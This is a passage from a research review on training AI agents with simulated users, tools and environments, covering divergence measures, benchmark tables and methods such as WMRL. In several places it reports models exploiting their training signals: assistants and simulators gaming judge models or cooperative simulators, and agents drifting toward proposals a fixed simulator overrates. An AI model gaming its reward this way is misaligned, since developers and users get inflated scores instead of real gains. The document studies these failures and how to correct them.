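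Another model described the user's behaviour in every conversation, including the kinds of request, the way the user reacted to replies, and the tone. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters. If P(c) is the share of real conversations in cluster c and Q(c) is the share of simulated ones, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(c) log( P(c) / M(c) ) + ½ Σ Q(c) log( Q(c) / M(c) )

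where M(c) is the average of P(c) and Q(c). It is zero when real and simulated users behave in each way equally often. To check the clusters, the researchers showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. They picked out the odd one 86.7% of the time.

| Compared with real users | Divergence, coding | Divergence, writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar aims | 0.028 | 0.020 |
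| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| UserLM-8b, fine-tuned on real users' messages | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mixed | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b mixed | 0.251 | 0.401 |

Even the best simulators were many times further from real users than real users were from one another. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced some demanding behaviour well, such as rejecting a proposed solution or asking for an alternative. But it rarely gave the terse, businesslike orders that real users give, and it added thanks, greetings and farewells that they leave out. One likely cause is the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. In a preliminary test on writing tasks, a small Qwen model was closer to real users before this training than after it.

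Mehri and colleagues tried to reduce the divergence by mixing two simulators, choosing one at random for each conversation. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced the divergence on coding from 0.246 to 0.226, which is still eight times the divergence between real users. Mixing helps when each simulator covers behaviour that the other misses, but it can also increase the divergence. Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to the open model gemma-4-31B raised it on coding from 0.297 to 0.346. Most of the 24 simulators behaved much like one another, which limits how much variety a developer can get by combining them.

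These figures probably overstate the gap somewhat. The real users in this version of WildChat talked to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, while the simulated users talked to a 2026 model, which may have given them less to complain about. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) limited this problem by keeping the assistant's side close to the original conversation, and still found systematic gaps across 795 conversations from four public datasets. It also found that a simulator can seem realistic to a judge model even when the simulator's range of vocabulary doesn't match people's.

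Asking a simulator to behave more like a person has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same 50 tasks. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a narrower instruction to be less polite, which reduced the gap between simulated and real users for some of the groups that simulators represented worst.

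### What models know about people's responses

Language models can simulate individual people poorly and still predict people's average behavior fairly well. GPT-4's predictions for the 70 American experiments correlated closely with the real effects but were too large. Correlation measures how well a model ranks effects and isn't affected by their scale. If three messages raised donations by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicted 2, 4 and 6, the correlation would be perfect. An agent that learned from this model would choose the right message but expect twice the actual benefit.

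The τ-bench results show a similar split between style and success rates. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the gap between simulated and human success rates across the levels. The gap was 9.6 points for GPT-4o, compared with 8.1 between two groups of people, even though GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for style. A developer who wants to know which tasks are difficult for an agent may therefore get a fair answer from a simulator that doesn't sound like a customer. Mehri and colleagues likewise found that simulators were most like people in what they requested and the background they supplied, and least like them in style and in how they moved the conversation along.

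Training depends more on individual conversations than on averages. An agent needs to recognise that "Daiki Johnson 80273" answers its question, and knowing the average customer's success rate doesn't teach it that. To predict answers in experiments, researchers can also train models directly on the results. *ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples: Centaur, which learned from 10 million choices in 160 psychology experiments, and Socrates, which learned from 2.9 million responses in social science studies. But participants in experiments usually choose from a fixed set of answers, while customers can say anything.

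### Assistants that people judged

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether a better simulated user produces a better assistant. They trained copies of one 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant, each with a different simulated user. All the simulators came from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

- In the simplest version, a prompt told the model to play a user with a particular aim.
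- Another version began each conversation with a real user's opening message, and the model wrote the rest.
- Another gave the model a personality, such as being impatient.
- For the last, they fine-tuned the model on the messages that users had written in WildChat.

Each practice conversation had at most five user messages. Two judge models read the conversation and the user's aim, which the assistant could not see, and each gave a score. GRPO used the average score as the reward. The judges and the training method were the same for every assistant, so the differences between assistants came from the simulated users.

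The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each person worked with two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns, choosing the better reply at each turn and continuing from it. They also compared the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks taken from real conversations, using other models as judges. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one, with 50% meaning no difference.

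| Simulated user in training | Judge models, on WildBench | People |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted to play a user | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Prompted, with a real opening message | 59.9% | not tested |
| Prompted, with a personality | 61.3% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training with the simplest simulator raised the assistant's score in conversations with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people had no clear preference between the trained and untrained assistants. We would expect this pattern if the assistant had learned to exploit the simulator. A weaker version of this explanation is that the assistant became good at serving unusually cooperative users, and few real people are that cooperative.

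People chose the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator over the untrained one 58.1% of the time, with a margin of error of about 4 points, and over the one trained with the simplest simulator 57.3% of the time. They often described it as personal and natural, though some found its replies too long. They praised the assistant trained with the simplest simulator for its complete, tidy drafts, but often said it was stiff and used too many bullet points.

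The gain was smaller with people than on WildBench. The tasks differed, but WildBench and the fine-tuned simulator's data also both come from WildChat. Although Suh and colleagues kept the two sets of conversations apart, the benchmark may favour an assistant trained with similar users. The assistant did not have this advantage in the study with people, so 58.1% is the better estimate of how much the real data helped.

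A more capable simulator did not make up for a lack of real data. Using larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, for the simulator with a personality did not produce clearly better assistants. When the researchers fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on real conversations from WildChat, the resulting assistants' success rates against the untrained assistant on WildBench were 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%. This fits the limit from information theory, because a larger model can learn more from the same real conversations but can't replace them.

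Realism mattered most on tasks where success depended on what the user wanted. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the creative writing requirements than the one trained with the simplest simulator. The two did not clearly differ in mathematics and coding. The study tested a small assistant without tools in short conversations, so it is only indirect evidence about agents that change bookings or issue refunds.

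### Customers who leave things out

If simulated customers give too much information, one remedy is to make them give less. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, did this without changing the customer's information or goals. They split each simulated reply into sentences and replaced some at random with the word "inaudible". The customer model's input still included its complete message, as if a caller didn't realise the line was bad.

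They trained agents with complete and incomplete customers, then tested each agent with both kinds on τ²-Bench's retail tasks and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks. The table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter agent and incomplete customers that lose 40% of their sentences.

| Customers in training | τ²-Bench, complete customers | τ²-Bench, incomplete customers | ToolWOZ, complete customers | ToolWOZ, incomplete customers |
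|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Complete | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| Incomplete | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Every agent did worse with incomplete customers. Agents that had trained with incomplete customers served them no better than agents that had trained with complete ones. Gradually raising the share of missing sentences did not reliably help either.

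Telling the agents to expect incomplete replies made them ask five times as often when a reply left something out, but their success on ToolWOZ barely changed. Bao and colleagues suggest that the agents could not tell which missing detail they still needed for the task. Ordinary GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so a well-chosen question gets no more than a pointless repeated search.

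STAGPO has the agent write a short note before each action, listing what the task needs, what is still missing and how it is trying to find out. It uses these notes to identify turns in different attempts where the agent was in the same situation, and gives more credit to the turns that led to better results. After training with simulated customers who gave incomplete information, a 4-billion-parameter agent completed 81.5% of ToolWOZ tasks with the same kind of customers, compared with 74.8% after ordinary GRPO. On τ²-Bench, STAGPO's gain over GRPO was 3.5 points, and another method scored within a point of STAGPO.

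All the customers in these tests were simulated. The "inaudible" marker shows the agent that something is missing, whereas a person who forgets to mention a second suitcase gives no such sign. The results with people may differ, but the experiment is a reason for caution about realistic simulators in general. Making a simulated user more difficult helps only if the training method can identify which of the agent's actions dealt with the difficulty.

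### Simulators that learn from real conversations

Developers of simulated users reply that the gap comes from using helpful assistants as users, and that a model trained on real users' messages would narrow it. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, give a theoretical reason to expect this to matter. Let J_real(π) be an agent's expected total reward with real users and J_sim(π) its expected total reward with simulated ones. For a conversation of H turns, they prove that

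|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ R_max × Σ (H − i) δ_i

where the sum runs over the turns i = 0, 1, …, H − 1. The term δ_i is the total difference, on a scale from 0 to 2, between the real and simulated probabilities of what the user does next at turn i, and R_max is the largest possible reward for one turn. An early error counts for more because it changes all the turns that follow.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and δ_i is 0.1 at every turn, the two totals can differ by at most 1.5 out of a possible 5 in a conversation of five turns. With ten turns, the limit is 5.5 out of 10. With 20 turns it is 21, which is more than the highest possible total of 20, so it no longer rules anything out. The similar theorem in *MOPO* averages the error over simulated steps, but this one averages it over conversations between the agent and real users, so a developer needs some of those conversations to measure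 it.

Wang and colleagues say that prompted simulators accept wrong answers and reveal the right answer too early, and that an agent can exploit both behaviours. They fine-tuned a simulator on real conversations, trained an agent with it, and report better results than with a prompted simulator.

A simulator fitted to one kind of conversation can do poorly on another. In the study by Mehri and colleagues, UserLM-8b, which had learned how people write to chatbots, had the lowest divergence of any single simulator on writing tasks, although its training data overlapped with the test conversations. On τ-bench, where users make customer service requests such as returning an order, it scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, compared with 76.0 for DeepSeek-V3.1. It gave almost twice as many names, numbers and other identifying details per message as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as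 the customer service agent.

For ODYSSIM, Zhou and colleagues collected a much broader set of 62 public datasets, with 21.4 million interactions that include online discussions, film dialogue and psychological experiments. Without any training on τ-bench, their 8-billion-parameter simulator scored 93.2 on the part of the index that covers reactions to problems, compared with 93.5 for people. But that part is only one of six, and the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3.1 had already scored 87.6 on it. Simulators trained with model judges also learned to exploit those judges, which the researchers reduced by adding detectors.

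*MIMESIS* trains simulated users both to imitate real people and to be deliberately difficult. It trained them first on real conversations, then on a dataset in which people explained why they had sent each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to reward 13 kinds of realistic behaviour, such as hiding a requirement, changing their goal halfway through, or failing to answer a question properly. The 9-billion-parameter version scored 94.0 on a benchmark of how closely simulated conversations match real ones, against 80.6 for Claude Opus 5.

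After freezing this simulator, the researchers trained one agent with it and, for comparison, another with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user. Across eight environments, three of them new to the agents, the agent trained with MIMESIS's simulator averaged 29.5 and the one trained with GPT-5.5 averaged 26.1. In another version, a separate model read the simulated user's private thoughts after each reply and wrote advice on how the agent could have done better. Training on this advice raised the average to 31.1, though the agent never saw the advice while doing the tasks.

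The final test used nine language models as users, and neither training simulator was among them. The agent trained with MIMESIS's simulator did better with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. Four of the nine had been built to simulate people, which makes the result more convincing than if all nine had been ordinary assistants that behave alike.

Suh and colleagues tested their assistants both with people and with a second fine-tuned simulator that had not been used in training. The test with the simulator gave the highest score, 82.8, to the assistant that people preferred. But it also gave the assistant trained with the simplest simulator 73.0, against 61.1 for the untrained one, a 12-point difference that people did not notice. The scores came from the same judge models that had supplied the training rewards, so the assistant may have learned to produce what those models score highly. MIMESIS's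 simulator is therefore probably a better training partner than GPT-5.5, but tests with other simulators can't show how much of the gain people would notice.

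## How much contact with reality does a simulator need?

Real conversations made simulated users better for training agents. Developers can base simulated tools and software on more kinds of real information: a list of existing services, the format of their tool calls, their source code, their stored data, or the results of actually running some of the agent's actions. Each source corrects some mistakes and leaves others, and a model has to imagine whatever the real information does not determine.

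### Programs with imagined rules

An environment that a language model writes once, as a program, gives consistent replies, but its rules may still be imagined.

A simulated shop can run correctly and still enforce a policy that no real shop has. Suppose a model writes a program for an online shop with a refund tool. The program accepts returns for 45 days and keeps 12% of the price as a restocking fee. An agent that refunds an $80 kettle on day 30 always returns $70.40 to the customer, and one that tries on day 46 always gets an error.

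Practice in a simulated shop can still be useful. If the tool's description states the 45-day limit, the agent learns to check the order date before it promises anything, which is a good habit in any shop. If the limit appears only in the code, the agent learns from its errors that refunds stop after 45 days, which is false elsewhere. Running the program gives exact information about the program but none about real shops, so the term I(X;S | D) is still zero for them.

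In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 such environments from little more than a list of 100 popular domain names. GPT-5 turned the list into descriptions of services such as shops and travel sites, and wrote ten tasks for each. It then designed a database with the records the tasks needed, and wrote the tools and the code to compare the database before and after the agent's work. If a piece crashed, GPT-5 received the error message and tried again, up to five times. An average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code, and building 100 cost about $57.

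To measure what running the code contributes, the researchers also trained agents on the same tasks and tools with GPT-5 writing every reply. The table shows success rates for Qwen3 agents of two sizes. The third test, MCP-Universe, uses real servers.

| Test | Agent's parameters | Untrained | GPT-5 writes each reply | GPT-5's programs run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley leaderboard | 8 billion | 53.8% | 52.5% | 65.9% |
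| Berkeley leaderboard | 14 billion | 61.3% | 67.7% | 70.2% |
| τ²-Bench | 8 billion | 26.4% | 31.3% | 33.5% |
| τ²-Bench | 14 billion | 36.7% | 31.4% | 39.0% |
| MCP-Universe | 8 billion | 6.7% | 6.2% | 11.2% |
| MCP-Universe | 14 billion | 8.4% | 10.6% | 12.3% |

The programs also did better than the simulator on all three tests with a 4-billion-parameter agent. GPT-5 supplied the rules in both cases, so the programs probably did better because their replies were more consistent, not because they were more accurate.

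The 8-billion-parameter agent's score on one set of single-turn Berkeley tests rose from 59.6% to 80.4%, but its multi-turn score rose only from 43.9% to 45.0%. Training gave a reward of −1 for any badly formatted tool call, which may explain part of the single-turn gain. After training, the agent still failed almost nine in ten tasks on the real servers.

The training environments had to be varied. Training on only 10 made a 4-billion-parameter agent much worse, while training on 100 improved it a lot and training on 526 improved it further. One likely reason is that an agent trained in many simulated shops can't rely on any one shop's refund limit.

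A program can run without crashing and still be broken. GPT-5.1 reviewed 100 of the environments, found bugs in 74, and judged 14% of the tasks impossible to complete. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), a separate project, reports that only 48.6% of the tasks on unchecked, model-written websites could be completed. Agents trained on these websites learned little because the websites caused many of their failures. Checking the environments beforehand improved training.

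Some environments have rules that don't need to be checked against the world. In *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, Du, Gong and colleagues (2026) turned programming exercises into about 13,000 environments. In one, the agent must find the number closest to 8 in a hidden sorted list by asking for one position at a time. The exercise's solution determines the right answer. To check that each exercise could be solved with the tools provided, they had a model write ten programs that used the tools, and kept the environment if at least one program passed every test.

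After this training, a 32-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 41.4% to 54.4% on τ-bench's retail tasks and from 66.8% to 80.8% on a sample of ALFWorld household tasks. Sorted lists contain no facts about shops or kitchens, so the agent must have learned ways of working rather than facts about those settings. Du and colleagues noticed that it planned further ahead before acting. Much of this benefit did not require reinforcement learning. Across six outside tests, the agent's average score rose from 42.3 to 49.6 with reinforcement learning, and to 47.9 when it imitated a stronger model's successful runs in the same environments.

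*VULCAN* starts from tool schemas, which are formal descriptions of each tool's name and arguments. It uses 232 tools in 14 executable environments to produce 78,000 training examples, and reports average gains of 10.5% to 15.8% in three evaluation settings. An agent can learn the correct form of a call from a real schema, but the schema rarely lists every condition under which the call will fail.

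### Copying real software

Source code does contain those conditions. Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis*, collected the code of more than 1,000 real MCP servers and had a model rewrite the tools as Python functions that run without the original service. The model also wrote tests for each function. It first tried to reproduce everything the original did. If the tests failed, it could simplify the internal logic as long as the input and output formats stayed the same.

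A refund tool copied this way could bring a real shop's limits into training, but the simplification might remove the rule that makes refunds difficult. The tests may not catch this, because a model that overlooks a rule in the code is likely to leave it out of the tests too.

Copying real software also changes which actions the agent practises. Shi and colleagues examined three earlier datasets, one based on public services and two on model-written tools. In all three, more than 75% of the tools only looked things up. They argue that easy-to-access public services mostly offer lookups, and that models inventing tools on their own produce the most common kinds. Their own collection had many more tools that change records.

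*Agent-World* (2026) uses real specifications of MCP servers and has an agent search the web for data to fill the databases. The records can be realistic even where a model wrote the code that handles them.

### Correcting rewards with a few real runs

Some real environments are already programs, but are slow to run. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) trained agents on past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to write the best prediction program. A solution's score is its percentile on the human leaderboard, and each real test can take up to 20 minutes on a GPU.

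Their method, WMRL, uses a frozen copy of the agent's starting model to read each solution and predict its score. The simulator checks for problems such as missing files and unsuitable library calls, then estimates the quality of the solution. It correctly predicted, for example, that one program would crash because it looked for a folder literally named "DATA_DIR". Each training step has four parts:

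1. The agent attempts eight competitions eight times each, and the simulator scores the solutions.
2. The researchers run all the solutions for at least one competition, so these have both a simulated score r̂ and a real score r. Such groups make up about 10% of the total.
3. They use these pairs to find a function f that converts simulated scores into real ones. It minimizes Σ (f(r̂) − r)² over all the pairs collected so far, and it can never fall as r̂ rises.
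4. GRPO updates the agent with the real scores where they exist and the converted scores elsewhere. Each group with real scores gets a weight of 1 + η²/η₀², against 1 for the others. Here η² is the recent average squared error of the converted scores, and η₀² is the same error at the end of a warm-up period.

The researchers start the conversion after 200 pairs and update it after every 64 new ones. With one real group per step, they start it after 25 steps and update it every eight steps.

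Suppose solutions with simulated scores of 0.6 and 0.8 both average 0.3 in reality. The function converts both scores to 0.3, so the agent no longer gets extra reward for whatever raised the simulated score. But the function can't reverse the order of two solutions, so if the simulator consistently scores the worse one higher, the function can at best make their scores equal.

Yang and colleagues proved that training on uncorrected simulated scores can leave a gap as large as a constant times B² below the best achievable score, where B is the simulator's largest systematic error. More training does not remove this term. With the corrections, the term becomes roughly B² / (1 + T/T₀), where T is the number of training steps and T₀ is a constant, so it shrinks towards zero as training continues.

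The proof assumes that the simulator's average prediction depends only on a solution's true score. Simulator exploitation breaks this assumption because a solution that uses a flattering trick gets a higher prediction than an equally good solution without the trick.

The table shows the 9-billion-parameter agent's average leaderboard percentile on two sets of competitions that it had not trained on.

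| Training | GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Real runs only | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Simulated scores only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Simulated scores and some real runs, no correction | not listed | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| WMRL | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Simply adding real runs to the simulated ones gained 0.7 and 1.5 points, and the corrections gained another 4.8 and 3.3. The real runs therefore helped more as a check on the simulator than as extra practice. The 4-billion-parameter agent showed a similar pattern. WMRL also beat training with real runs alone by 1.2 to 3.1 points across both agents, but MLE-Dojo's test set has only 14 competitions, so it is safer to conclude that WMRL matched real training with about a third of the computing.

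Yang and colleagues add that if the simulator becomes unreliable, the method falls back towards training on real runs. The settings limit this fallback by capping the weight of a real group at 4. With one real group out of eight, the simulated scores still carry 7/11, or 64%, of the weight at that cap.

### Testing what the agent now favours

Real tests cost far more in Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. The agent, Qwen3.8-27B, proposes changes to the recipe for training a language model, such as a different way of lowering the learning rate. Each real test requires training a model from scratch, which takes about 45 GPU-hours for a model with 486 million parameters. At that rate, testing 25,600 proposals would cost over $16 million.

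The researchers first put the results of 100 real experiments in the prompt of GPT-6 Sol, which served as the simulator. In each round of practice, the agent received a training task with up to eight earlier results and wrote eight proposals. GPT-6 Sol predicted how much each proposal would improve the model, and the agent's reward was that prediction, scaled to suit the task. Invalid and repeated proposals earned less, and unusual ones earned a small bonus.

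After steps 16, 40 and 64, the researchers ran real tests of the agent's current proposals with the highest predicted gains and added the results to GPT-6 Sol's prompt, without changing its weights. By step 96, they had run 100 additional experiments, while the simulator had scored about 24,600 proposals. This simulator predicts only a gain, which is easier than predicting a full reply. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) cites as a precedent MuZero, a game-playing program that predicts rewards and good moves without reconstructing the whole board or screen.

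The final test ran the agent's proposals for real in 60 situations from training tasks held back for testing. Improvement was measured in thousandths of a bit per byte, where a model that needs fewer bits to encode each byte of text predicts it better. The untrained agent's proposals made models worse by an average of 7.9, while the trained agent's improved them by 17.1. GPT-6 Sol, which had scored the agent's practice, gained only 6.5 with its own proposals.

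Gains differed widely between model families. The 12 situations involving the Qwen3 family had an average gain of 67.6 and account for nearly four-fifths of the total gain. In the 17 involving NanoChat, another model family, the agent's proposals made models slightly worse.

The agent with the updated simulator did better in 74% of the situations than an agent whose simulator kept only the first 100 results. The fixed simulator's accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72% at step 16 to 37% at step 128, worse than guessing, because the agent had moved towards proposals that the simulator overrated. With regular real tests, accuracy was still 61% at step 128.

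For example, the fixed simulator predicted a gain from a change to NanoChat's optimizer, the procedure that updates a model's weights, but the change made the model worse. By step 64, the agent included the change in 79% of its NanoChat proposals, up from 30%. With real tests, the first round exposed the mistake, and the share fell to 8%.

### Where to spend the real runs

Testing the highest-rated actions targets overestimates. Suppose again that 100 plans each succeed half the time, but random errors make the best-looking one seem to succeed 75% of the time. If a real test reveals a plan's true success rate, testing the ten best-looking plans lowers the highest remaining estimate to about 62%, while testing ten at random barely changes it.

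Lin and colleagues compared three ways of using the second 100 experiments. Testing the agent's highest-rated proposals led to an average gain of 17.1, adding 100 random results from the stock collected before training led to 14.8, and testing a random selection of the agent's current proposals led to 10.8. However, the comparison covers one kind of task, and a few Qwen3 situations strongly affect the averages.

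A third option is to try actions in the real environment when the simulator's confidence is low or when several simulators give different predictions. Lin and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. *MLE-World* (2026) offers indirect evidence from a system that searches for good machine learning programs. The system uses a simulator to predict each program's output and a confidence score to decide when to run the program for real. On new programs, predictions with higher confidence were right more often, so confidence can help locate mistakes. But like MOPO's penalty, this option can miss mistakes that have high confidence or that several simulators share.

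The top-rated strategy would miss valid actions that the simulator wrongly rejects, because they never get a high rating. It would probably be sensible to use most real runs on actions the agent now favours and a few on actions the simulator rejects, though I know of no experiment that has tried this mixture. Developers can also, for example, supply real search results at the start of a simulated episode, or add real practice afterwards, like the 5,000 steps that improved DreamGym's agents.

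### Changed systems and unrecorded actions

Recordings of a system can go out of date. If there is a 10% chance that an airline has changed its seat rule since the last recording, even a perfect recording gives only 0.53 bits of information about the current rule, instead of 1. In their survey of agent environments, Li and colleagues note that synthetic environments often fail to represent changing interfaces, delays and real user behaviour, and that the real world keeps changing.

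Real runs during training can reveal a change in the real system, but corrections may lag. WMRL fits its conversion to every pair it has collected. If the system changed after 1,000 pairs, the next 64 would make up only 6% of the data, and the agent would still be rewarded for what used to work.

Other actions are missing because agents aren't allowed to try them. *ScaleEnv* (2026) points out that safety policies on real systems leave few tasks that change anything. Recordings may therefore contain thousands of lookups and hardly any refunds, deletions or payments. Simulators also make more mistakes when an action changes several records, so recordings are scarcest for the actions that are hardest to simulate.

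Developers also can't easily measure a simulator's errors. Liu and colleagues could check simulated replies in EnvSimBench because they could run the tools' code, and they caution that systems with unwritten rules or no executable copy need separate validation. If no record or document shows what happens when an agent refunds a partly used ticket, someone has to refund one to find out. They could do this safely in a test copy of the airline's system, but the result would be reliable only if the copy followed the same rules as the live system.
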